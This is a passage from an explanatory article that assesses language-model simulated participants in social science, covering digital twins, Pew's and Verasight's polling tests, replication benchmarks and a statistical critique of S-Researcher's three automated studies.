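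In a second study, 12 researchers tried the tool on their own designs. It produced 521 criticisms, which the researchers often found exaggerated. They lowered the severity rating 199 times and raised it 51 times. Some criticisms matched problems that had already come up in the field. One researcher was surveying women in Ethiopia, and the tool flagged a question that asked even women without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Her team had recently fixed similar problems.

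The same researcher found that some of the simulated participants' assumptions didn't hold in Ethiopia, and another described the simulated Indians as a 1980s archetype. Both still found many of the criticisms useful, which supports the claim that flawed simulated participants can help reveal problems with a question. Simulated piloting didn't reliably save time. Of the 11 researchers who answered, four said they spent less time than they would have reviewing the study alone, and five said they spent more.

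### Studies written as programs

A published study often describes its procedure in a few sentences and scatters the exact wording across appendices. Someone who wants to reuse the design has to reconstruct it. Liu and colleagues make the design itself a program, with two operations for everything that involves participants. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" poses a question and returns the answers. The rest, such as assigning groups, repeating rounds and calculating payments, is ordinary code in the programming language Python. The core of the leader game could look like this:

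```
for amount in [2, 5, 8]:
    for reason in ["chose", "was required"]:
        group = followers[amount, reason]
        Show(group, f"The leader {reason} to give {amount} tokens.")
        answers[amount, reason] = Ask(group, "How many of your 10 tokens do you give?")
```

The treatment is easy to inspect in this form. The voluntary and forced groups differ by a couple of words, and a researcher can judge whether those words are enough to convey the leader's intentions. "Ask" also has a setting that keeps a question out of the participants' memory, so a researcher could check whether followers noticed that the leader had no choice, without influencing their later answers.

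To build such a program from a paper, a language model extracts the materials, participants, procedure, responses and analysis, and links each item to its source. It flags anything missing or contradictory for the researcher to resolve. For example, in a 1995 study of anchoring, people estimated quantities after seeing a high or low number. The model couldn't read some of those numbers in the scanned paper, so the tool marked them as missing and the researcher filled them in from the original table. Once the researcher approves, the tool generates the code, checks it and does a trial run.

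Twelve social scientists tested the tool on studies they knew well, including some of their own. Extraction took 10 to 30 minutes per study, and the researcher's review took about 20 minutes. The tool flagged 98 issues, between 4 and 15 per study. In one case, the scale in the paper's methods section didn't match the one used in the experiment. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 6 for how well the reconstruction matched the study and 5 for how easy it was to review and revise.

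The 98 issues are only those the tool noticed. Liu and colleagues didn't plant errors or otherwise measure how many it missed, so the accuracy of the approved programs is unknown. Reviewers who know a study less well would probably need more than 20 minutes and catch fewer problems. Even a perfect reconstruction would reproduce any flaws in the original design. Liu and colleagues recommend simulated runs for inspecting and prototyping a study, but say that claims about people still need human evidence.

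### What to check before the run

Agents can check whether a design is complete and whether its code runs, so the researcher's time is better spent on problems that can't be seen in the output. Hazra and colleagues list 18 common pitfalls of experimental design, several of which apply directly to automated studies.

- State in one sentence what each variable stands for, and then think of another reason why someone might score high on it. If there is an obvious one, add a second measure.
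- Put the texts for all groups side by side and look for differences other than the treatment. In the leader game, followers might take a forced gift of 8 tokens as a hint that the experimenter considers 8 the right amount. The comparison between forced and voluntary gifts would then reflect more than the leader's intentions.
- Decide what the comparison group can support. The 2-token group can show whether larger gifts lead to more giving. Only a group without a leader could show whether having a leader helps at all.
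- Use several wordings of the same treatment. A hundred followers who all read one sentence give a precise answer about that sentence, and the effect may disappear with another.
- Look for rules that push the simulation towards the expected result. The software of Guo and colleagues adds a "correction event" whenever the simulation departs from its storyline. That may be reasonable for re-enacting the Cuban Missile Crisis, their test case, but it would ruin a test of a hypothesis.
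- Check when the simulation stops. In Manning and colleagues' auction, 80 of the 343 runs reached the limit of 20 statements before the bidding had finished. These were probably the auctions with the richest bidders, so dropping them could bias the average price.
- Fix the main comparison in advance, and don't control for anything that the treatment could have changed.
- Run the study with a handful of simulated participants and read their complete records. Compare each written answer with the value that the program stored.

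## How simulated participants are built and how well they match people

The leader game's protocol specifies what each follower sees, but the experimenter still has to turn one general-purpose language model into 600 different followers. Researchers do this in four main ways, which differ in how much they rely on data from real people.

### Four ways to build a simulated participant

The cheapest way to build a simulated participant is to put a demographic profile in the prompt, such as "You are a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Republican". Argyle and colleagues built their silicon sample this way. Some researchers add a life story or a personality description. The prompt doesn't change the model, so anything the model adds about nurses from Ohio comes from its original training text. Small changes to the prompt can change the results substantially. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026)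 found that changing only the order of the facts about respondents, and not their wording, could move estimates of public opinion by 10 percentage points or more.

Systems also differ in the format of the answer. Most have the model pick an option, but *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method in which the model replies in its own words. Software then compares the reply with a reference statement for each point on the scale and splits the rating among the points whose statements the reply resembles.

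A digital twin replaces the general profile with data about one person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and put each transcript into a prompt. Other twins use a long list of a person's survey answers. Twins cost more than profiles because researchers must first interview or survey each person, but they can then compare each twin's answers with the real person's.

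Fine-tuning continues a model's training on records of human behaviour, which makes the model more likely to give the answers people gave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did.

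S-Researcher's loop of scoring, explaining, rewriting and retraining also changes the model, but it can run without human data. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 27.4%, but a language model scored the answers, so the gains show only that the answers moved closer to what that model rates as realistic behaviour. If the judge and the simulated followers reflect the same error, such as the assumption that people always repay generosity, the loop will strengthen that error and the score will still rise.

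### What counts as a match

Researchers compare simulated and human answers in several ways, and a simulation can do well on one and badly on another. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) distinguishes individual accuracy (whether each simulated answer matches the corresponding person's answer) from marginal fidelity (whether the share of simulated participants choosing each option matches the human share).

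Matching individuals can conflict with matching the distribution of answers across a group. Suppose that among people with the same profile, 60% sleep seven to nine hours a night and 40% sleep five or six. A simulation that always gives the most likely answer matches 60% of individuals, but its results show everyone sleeping seven to nine hours. A simulation that draws answers at random in those proportions gets the distribution right, but matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of individuals. A pollster would want the second simulation, while someone predicting what a particular customer will do would want the first.

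Neither comparison tests whether the simulation reproduces the relationships between people's answers to different questions. A simulated sample could have the right share of people who trust strangers and the right share who give generously, but the wrong overlap between the two groups. A study of whether trust leads to generosity would then be wrong even though both shares were correct. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their twins could have this problem.

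Measures of how well simulated participants match people also need a baseline. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a 2026 test in which 27 language models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 social media posts. The predictions were right 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time, because most people don't comment on or share most posts. In a second test, on likes and dislikes only, the best models distinguished people to some extent, scoring 0.29 on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

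### Pew Research Center's test of digital twins

The most detailed test of digital twins in opinion polling comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared twins with real respondents on nearly 300 questions. The respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative group of randomly selected adults. Pew built twins of 6,700 people who answered a survey in January 2026, 3,398 who answered one in March and 4,981 who answered one in April.

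The twins had unusually detailed profiles. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists the usual demographics, along with details such as religious attendance, union membership and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. Pew added 71 variables from a 2025 survey of political values, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether Social Security benefits should be cut. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also wrote an "expert reflection" on each person, a short commentary on what the profile implied. Each twin answered one question at a time, with access to its earlier answers, and received the questions in the same order and language as its human counterpart.

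Pew used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the main comparison. On average, the twins' percentages differed from the human ones by 12 points, and the error was over 15 points on about 28% of questions. By comparison, a simple random sample of 5,000 people has a sampling margin of error of about 1.4 points. Pew repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1, which had an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus on the same survey.

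The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. On current events, the twins usually overstated the differences between the parties. These figures from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) are percentages, and each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Opinion | Democrats: people | Democrats: twins | Republicans: people | Republicans: twins |
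|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump (April) | 5 | 8 | 69 | 88 |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 9 | 9 | 67 | 93 |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 19 | 10 | 65 | 94 |
| The conflict will leave Iranians worse off | 56 | 94 | 17 | 13 |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | 11 | 1 | 67 | 35 |

The last row shows the opposite error, with a simulated gap between the parties of 34 points and a real gap of 56. A researcher therefore couldn't correct the results by shrinking every simulated difference between the parties.

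The twins also gave much less varied answers than people did. In 47% of questions, there was at least one option that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents. Pew Research Center found that 98% of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of people. Answers about everyday behaviour were also more uniform. When asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of twins and 36% of people chose "some days". No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more.

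The twins also expressed uncertainty much less often than people did. Pew Research Center found that, on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, even though the twins had been told that it was realistic not to know things.

The results depended on the choice of model, and a researcher who used only one would not have seen the difference. Pew Research Center reports that 69% of people were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of the Opus twins and 100% of the GPT twins. But on whether most big issues have clear solutions, the GPT twins were much closer to people (57%, against 56% of people) than the Opus twins were (25%). The GPT twins tended to choose the ends of scales and the Opus twins the middle. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% of the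 GPT twins and 46% of the Opus twins.

Pew has an interest in the result because polling people is its main work, but it published its prompts and the variables in its profiles. The more important limitation is that it tested only one way of using these models, without fine-tuning them on human answers, and most of the questions were about politics. Pew also notes that asking a model directly for the percentage of a group that holds an opinion is generally more accurate than using twins. It chose twins because they give a complete set of answers for each respondent, so the data can be analyzed like a real survey.

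### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Pew expects that newer models could reduce the errors. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve its twins' accuracy, and that some of these changes made it worse. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample averages out random differences between respondents but does not remove an error they all share.

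Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* judged simulated polls against election results rather than against human polls, which are themselves imperfect. In 14 Senate races, the typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of human polls on the same day. This gap is much smaller than Pew's results might suggest. Verasight sells surveys of people and benefits from the finding that human polls were more accurate, so an independent test would be more convincing.

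### Stable answers can be wrong

In January 2026, 37% of the people in Pew's panel approved of Trump's performance, and by April 34% did. Among the twins, approval was 46% both times. A researcher with only the simulated surveys would have seen the same result twice and might reasonably have concluded that the measurement was reliable.

Running a simulation again with the same prompts, as S-Researcher did in its three runs of the leader game, tests its stability, meaning how much the results vary by chance. A harder test of stability is to change details that should not matter, such as the order of facts in the profile, and Kennedy and colleagues found that models can fail it. Measuring accuracy requires a comparison with people, however many times the simulation is run. In the snow-shovel survey, GPT-4's answers were perfectly stable, but their unanimity was a reason to doubt them.

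People's answers can also change over time, which affects how to judge a digital twin. If someone answers a question differently two weeks later, even a perfect model of that person would not match both answers.

### What "85% as accurate as the person" means

The best-known favourable result on digital twins takes this instability into account. The participants of Park and colleagues answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The twins, built from the interviews, predicted the first set of answers. Park and colleagues then divided the twins' accuracy by the people's own consistency:

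share of a person's answers that the twin matched ÷ share that the person repeated two weeks later = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% = 0.85

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a similar ratio in *Twin-2K-500*, which used over 500 survey questions to build twins of about 2,000 Americans. The twins matched about 72% of people's answers, and the people gave the same answer about 82% of the time when asked again, a ratio of 88%.

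Dividing the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, since nobody can predict an answer that a person gives at random. In the study by Park and colleagues, twins built from only demographic information reached a ratio of 0.71, lower than that of twins built from interviews. Four of five experiments produced the expected effect in people, and the same four produced it in the interview-based twins.

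Although the ratio was 0.85, the twins were right about 69% of the time. Even a twin with no personal information would have a ratio above zero. With demographics alone the ratio was 0.71, so the interview closed about half of the remaining gap to 1.

A ratio near 1 would not prove that a twin captures anything about the individual. Suppose everyone answers "yes" to a question with a probability of 70%, independently each time. People then repeat their own answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a twin that always answers "yes" matches 70% of first answers. The ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.58 = 1.2, even though the twin gives the same answer for everyone.

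Other studies use similar language for different quantities. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites work in which simulated consumers reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. That figure measures how well the simulation ranked products by people's intention to buy them, in 57 surveys on personal-care products. This may be enough for a company choosing between products, but it doesn't show that the simulation can predict what an individual customer will buy.

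Toubia and colleagues (2025) later tested twins on new material in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The average correlation between twins and their human counterparts was only about 0.2. A correlation this low is compatible with a high rate of matching answers. If 90% of people choose the same option, twins that all choose it will be right 90% of the time without capturing any differences between people. Correlation measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers, which is what matters in a study of individual differences.

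The study identified five distortions:

- Stereotyping: the twins' answers depend too much on the group a person belongs to.
- Too little individuation: twins of different people are too similar.
- Representation bias: twins are more accurate for some kinds of people than for others.
- Ideological bias: the twins' answers lean towards particular political positions.
- Hyper-rationality: twins know more and reason more consistently than the people they model.

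Predicting answers to new kinds of questions also seems to be hard for conventional statistics. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave language models a Taiwanese voter's answers to some questions in a 2024 election survey and had them predict the answers to entirely different ones. The models were right 52% of the time. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was less than 6 points better, even though Ku had trained it on other voters' answers to the same survey. Reporting only the average would hide how much the language models' accuracy varied, from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty, perhaps the most important issue in Taiwanese politics.

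### Do simulated experiments find the right effects?

Simulated participants could be useful in experiments even if they are poor substitutes for people in surveys, because an error that is the same in every group cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's average from another's. For example, if every simulated follower gives 2 tokens too many whatever the leader does, the difference between the groups' averages doesn't change.

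The strongest evidence for this is the study behind the 0.85 correlation that Miller reports. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues first circulated it as a working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people's responses to the materials for each condition, and the researchers compared the average responses across conditions.

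GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. The taz article *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones and that human forecasters made the same mistake.

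A simulation's predictions can correlate highly with human results and still have large errors, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three treatments change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true effect. A campaign could use such a simulation to choose which of three messages to test first, but not to judge whether the best one is worth its cost. With enough human data, a researcher could estimate the exaggeration and correct for it.

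The same team also tested simulations against 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower but still similar to those of expert forecasters. The results support using simulation to choose among treatments in ordinary survey experiments, especially when the alternative is asking a few colleagues to guess.

*A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2025) repeated 156 published experiments with three language models in place of human participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where the original study had found no significant effect, the simulations found one up to 83% of the time.

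If a simulation gives a significant result for 81% of the effects that exist and 83% of those that don't, a significant result is about equally likely either way, so it is no evidence that the effect is real. Simulations probably do somewhat better than this, because the two percentages are the highest across the models, and some of the original studies may have had too few participants to detect real effects. But these results do suggest that simulations cannot weed out ideas that won't work, which is one of the main things researchers want to use them for.

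Simulations also often fail to reproduce interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* cites an earlier version of the replication, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. In the leader game, the effect of a larger gift on giving is a main effect. The experiment tests the importance of the leader's intentions through an interaction, by checking whether the size of the gift matters more when the leader gave it freely.

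### The two versions of HumanStudy-Bench

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), who turn published studies into programs, also use such programs to test simulated participants. *HumanStudy-Bench* reconstructs 12 classic studies of individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology. It runs each study with 10 language models and four kinds of prompt, using as many simulated participants as the original had human ones.

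Their main score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each test, they calculate how strongly each dataset supports a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, as probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the probability that both are in the same state:

score = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h stands for the human data and a for the simulated agents. If the human data leave no doubt about a positive effect, the score is a₊, the support for a positive effect in the simulated data. If the simulated data supported all three possibilities equally, the score would be one third. Single models scored 0.397 on average, which is not much better.

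The follow-up, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the 12 studies but scores only 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. It also averages the scores differently. The highest score rose from 0.53 to 0.59. On average across the 10 models, the description of the participant made little difference to the score.

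| What the prompt contained | Average score |
|---|---|
| The task only | 0.46 |
| Task and an instruction to act as a human participant | 0.44 |
| The same, with demographics | 0.48 |
| The same, with demographics and a life story | 0.47 |

Adding demographics to simulated participants slightly improved their agreement with people. Adding a life story made no difference on average, because it improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and worsened it on 11. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding detail makes a simulated participant more realistic.

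When people showed a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. In an experiment on framing, people prefer a sure outcome when the options are described as gains and a gamble when the same options are described as losses. The simulated participants often chose the sure option under both descriptions. Even when the direction was right, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

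The first version also checked whether the effects that are large in people are large in simulations. The correlation between effect sizes was at most 0.31 for any model and prompt. Ashokkumar and colleagues found a strong correlation, but with very different materials. Their experiments mostly had people read something and answer survey questions, whereas HumanStudy-Bench mixes estimation tasks, games and judgements about other people. Success at predicting reactions to a message probably doesn't carry over to an experiment like the leader game.

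In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models don't match people better. But the 10 models they tested are mostly small or fast ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so the claim is untested for the strongest models. Some conclusions also depend on the scoring. In the first version, mixing the answers of all 10 models gave worse results than a typical single model, while in the second the mixture did at least as well as most single models.

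### Why simulated answers differ from human ones

The loss of variety is partly a consequence of prediction itself. The variance of human answers, a measure of how spread out they are, has two parts:

total variance = variance between the averages of different profiles + average variance among people with the same profile

A simulation that gives everyone the typical answer for their profile preserves the differences between profiles but loses the differences among people who share one. Ku found that the random forest also lost variance, which suggests that the problem is not limited to language models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to questions on immigration and morals retained only about 24% of the variance in the World Values Survey. Wang and colleagues also found that S-Researcher's simulations varied less than human data.

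Low variance in simulated responses can make a small difference between groups look large. Researchers often calculate an effect size by dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If two groups differ by 3 tokens and the standard deviation is 3, the effect size is 1. If the variance is a quarter as large, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the same difference gives an effect size of 2. Lower variance also makes p-values smaller, which may explain some of the significant results that Cui and colleagues found where the original studies had none.

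Stereotyping distorts the variation that remains in simulated answers. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average, so a researcher who asks a model how unemployed people differ from everyone else may do worse than one who assumes no difference. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Kennedy and colleagues also found that accuracy drops for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. These findings weaken the popular argument that simulated participants could represent people who are hard to recruit.

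Models don't always distort group differences in the same direction. Ratto found that they exaggerate differences on some topics and compress them on others. Pew's twins mostly exaggerated the differences between the parties, while Verasight's pulled each party towards an even split and were wrong by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, describe exaggeration as the general tendency in Pew's data, but a researcher using another model can't assume it will have the same tendency.

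Language models also get more facts right than people do. Pew's surveys included 13 factual questions, which people answered correctly about half the time and twins about 80% of the time. For example, 52% of people and 98% of twins correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press. When a twin didn't give the correct answer, it nearly always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong answer, so twins would be poor participants for research on misinformation, or for testing whether a public information campaign teaches people anything.

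A remaining concern is that a model may reproduce a famous experiment's published result from memory, without simulating anyone, and would then fail on a new experiment. The evidence suggests this is a smaller problem than it might seem, at least for experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues found high correlations for studies whose results the model could not have read. In the first version of HumanStudy-Bench, the models usually recognised the studies but still failed to reproduce them, and their scores were lowest on the well-known strategic games. Disguising the studies changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

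Memory may matter more in polling. Verasight tested a digital-twin system called THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pew found no such advantage on the more than 120 questions in its three surveys that it had asked before, where the average error was also 12 points. Old polls can even mislead a model. The twins put Trump's approval in 2026 at 46%, close to the 47% that Pew had measured in February 2025.

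## Three automated studies checked against human data

Wang and colleagues offer three studies as evidence that S-Researcher can do useful social science, one for each of its modes of reasoning.

| Study | Question | Simulated participants | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture (induction) | How does contact between neighbours shape the culture of a whole population? | 100 | A theory from 1997 |
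| Classrooms (deduction) | Which pupils get the teacher's attention? | 5,525 pupils in 221 classrooms | A survey of Chinese schools |
| Leader game (abduction) | How do a leader's gift and intentions affect what followers give? | 600 followers | An experiment with 120 people |

Only the classroom study and the leader game use data from people. The culture study compares a simulation with a theory, although Wang and colleagues count this as validation too.

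### Cultures on a grid

The culture study places 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent has a taste in music, a diet, a style of dress, a political orientation and a favourite leisure activity, with five possible values for each. Agents interact with their neighbours and may change as a result. Over 100 rounds, average similarity (the share of the five features on which two agents agree) rose from 0.20 to 0.24. The number of distinct cultural "islands" fell from about 100 to about 65.

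Wang and colleagues present the rise from 0.20 to 0.24 as local convergence, which they defined in 2025 as the average similarity between neighbours. But 0.24 is too low to be that average. By the last round, half of all neighbouring pairs agreed on at least three of the five features, and those pairs alone would bring the average to at least 0.30. The figure is about right for all pairs of agents, whether or not they are neighbours. The most common value of each feature ended with a share of 32–37%. If 35% of agents share one value and the rest divide evenly among the other four, two agents picked at random agree on that feature 23% of the time (0.35² + 4 × 0.1625²). Neighbours therefore probably became much more alike than the rise to 0.24 suggests.

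In a well-known model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, neighbours grow alike while the population stays diverse. In the model, which Axelrod (1997) reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the computer repeatedly picks an agent and one of its neighbours. The two interact with a probability equal to their similarity, and if they do, the agent copies one feature on which they differ. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so a border between two completely different cultures is permanent.

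Wang and colleagues are only partly right to stress that they gave the agents no social theory and that the pattern came from the language model's reasoning, not from coded rules. The simulation made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is one of Axelrod's two assumptions, and the research question that started the study mentioned it too. The language model only had to supply the other assumption, that agents who interact become more alike.

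The theory could also have entered through the training data. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* lists ten papers that analyse, extend or borrow the model, and S-Researcher's report on the study named Axelrod's theory. The study used a 10 × 10 grid with five features and five values, which is one of the settings Axelrod used. Wang and colleagues had also used it in 2025 to simulate Axelrod's model by name. Design agents that had no exposure to the theory would be unlikely to arrive at the same numbers.

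Researchers disagree about how much such knowledge explains. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised an experiment in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same name, and whole populations settled on one. They described the game to 14 language models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents in the experiment might therefore have been reproducing a result from the literature.

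The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game isn't enough, because the models believed they were playing against a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful name, the population would never have agreed on one. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a script.

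A later experiment gives each side some support, because it found that agreement came partly from a shared preference and partly from real negotiation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, noticed that all the agents in such a game saw the list of names in the same order, which could lead them to the same choice without any negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, populations still reached agreement in seven of eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long.

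For the culture study, this suggests that recall of Axelrod's theory is a bigger problem for the design than for the agents' behaviour. A design agent that recalls the theory can set up a simulation likely to produce the familiar pattern, whereas an individual agent that recalls it can do little to keep a population of 100 diverse.

More seriously, the result doesn't match the theory at these settings. With five features and five values per feature on a 10 × 10 grid, Axelrod's model ended with a single culture in all ten runs. Diversity lasted only when there were more values per feature. The model ended with an average of 3.2 regions with ten values and 20 with fifteen.

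S-Researcher may have ended with 65 islands because its population had not finished converging. One of Axelrod's runs, with ten values per feature, took about 81,000 events to settle, where an event is one agent's chance to change. If each simulated agent had one such chance per round, S-Researcher's runs stopped after 10,000 events. Wang and colleagues describe the population as having stabilised, but confirming that would take a longer run.

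Even if the diversity lasted, Axelrod's mechanism might not be the reason. Flache and Macy repeated the fifteen-value simulation in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, then let agents occasionally change a feature at random. A rate of just one in a thousand reduced the average from about 20 regions to 1.55, because random changes give isolated neighbours something in common again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so simulated agents probably make such changes too. If they stay diverse anyway, the reason may just be that they tend not to change their views.

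It is also unclear what result would have counted against the theory. The 2025 simulation used the same grid, features, values and number of rounds. The average similarity of neighbours passed 0.50, and the population had 35 to 40 regions. Wang and colleagues took both that result and the later 65 islands as confirmation of the theory.

Researchers often check simulations against a theory. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), whose September 2026 version audits 576 simulations of social behaviour, examines among other things whether each one used human data as its reference. Among simulations of how norms, institutions and culture emerge, 24% did. The paper objects that agreement between two models doesn't show that either resembles a society. Axelrod's model was itself a thought experiment about why differences persist, not a summary of measurements.

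### Which pupils get the teacher's attention

The classroom study does use human data, from the China Education Panel Survey. S-Researcher proposed three hypotheses about what attracts a teacher's attention: a pupil's communication skills (the Expression Hypothesis), academic achievement (Merit) and family status (Elite). It ran one simulation for each hypothesis, with different decision rules for the agents. The simulated pupils had the profiles of real pupils in the survey, which also records how much attention pupils receive.

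Wang and colleagues then compared how the simulation and the survey ranked pupils by attention. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Hypothesis | Rank correlation, simulation and survey | Variation in attention that the survey variable explains |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | 0.152 | 12.1% |
| Merit | 0.122 | 0.6% |
| Elite | 0.113 | 0.4% |

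The Expression Hypothesis had the highest correlation, 0.152, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulation identified the dominant factor. But all three correlations are very weak. The Expression Hypothesis simulation accounts for about 2% of the variation in pupils' ranks (0.152² ≈ 0.023).

The lead is also small. If the Expression and Merit correlations came from two separate groups of 5,525 pupils, a gap of 0.03 or more would arise by chance about one time in nine. Both correlations come from the same pupils, which could make the comparison more precise, but pupils in the same classroom aren't independent of each other, which makes it less precise. The order of the hypotheses stayed the same from the fifth round to the thirtieth, but every round uses the same pupils and survey, so the later rounds aren't independent evidence for that order.

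The last column of the table comes from a regression on the survey. Wang and colleagues offer it as independent support, but it isn't independent, because the same survey supplied the simulated pupils' profiles. It is still the better study. Communication alone explains 12.1% of the variation in attention, a correlation of √0.121 = 0.35, so ranking the pupils by that one survey variable would match the attention data more than twice as well as the simulation did, with almost no effort.

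The simulations based on communication and achievement also performed almost equally well, although communication explains about 20 times as much variation in the survey. Achievement's correlation with attention is only about √0.006 = 0.08, but the simulation based on it reached 0.122. Something all three simulations shared must have produced much of the agreement. For example, the simulated teachers may have responded to talkative pupils under every hypothesis.

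Wang and colleagues argue that simulation, unlike regression, shows the process. In their simulation, expressive pupils gain a little attention in each round and the advantage accumulates. A regression can't establish whether talking attracts attention or attention encourages pupils to talk, which would be a good reason to simulate. But this simulation assumes that talking comes first, so it can't establish the direction either.

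One comparison does test the process, and the simulation did badly on it. The survey interviewed pupils twice, and 16.6% of those who received little attention the first time received a lot the second time. In the simulation, only 1.8% did so between the early and late rounds. Part of the difference may be measurement error, since pupils whose situation hasn't changed can still answer differently, and nobody knows how many simulated rounds correspond to the time between the two interviews. Still, a teacher who relied on the simulation would think that overlooked pupils almost never get much attention later.

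### The leader game with human followers

The leader game had the strongest check of the three. Wang and colleagues recruited 120 people to play it under the same six conditions. For each condition, they compared the simulated followers' average contribution with the people's average. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.915.

This sounds precise, but it is a correlation over six points, however many followers are behind each one. A standard way to calculate its margin of error, the Fisher transformation, converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

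z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.915 ÷ 0.085) = 1.56

The standard error of z depends only on the number of points, and with six points it is 1 ÷ √(6 − 3) = 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.56 − 1.96 × 0.58 = 0.43 to 1.56 + 1.96 × 0.58 = 2.69, which corresponds to correlations from 0.40 to 0.99.

The interval is rough because the formula assumes that the six conditions are a random sample of possible conditions, but S-Researcher chose them. Still, it shows that the data are compatible with anything from a moderate to an almost perfect match. Adding simulated followers wouldn't narrow the interval, but with 30 conditions the same correlation would have an interval of 0.83 to 0.96.

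A high correlation is also easy to get in this game. People give more when the leader gives more, so any rule with that property will correlate well with their behavior. We can estimate how well from the regression coefficients that Wang and colleagues report.

| Effect on followers' contributions | Simulated followers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the leader's gift | 0.794 | 0.491 |
| Gift forced instead of voluntary | 0.104 | 0.251 |

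Suppose simulated followers simply copied the leader's amount and ignored whether it was forced. If the coefficients are standardised and the two effects add up, the correlation between these followers' contributions and people's averages would be 0.491 ÷ √(0.491² + 0.251²) = 0.89. If the coefficients are in tokens, the correlation would be higher. This simple copying rule would therefore do about as well as the 600 simulated followers.

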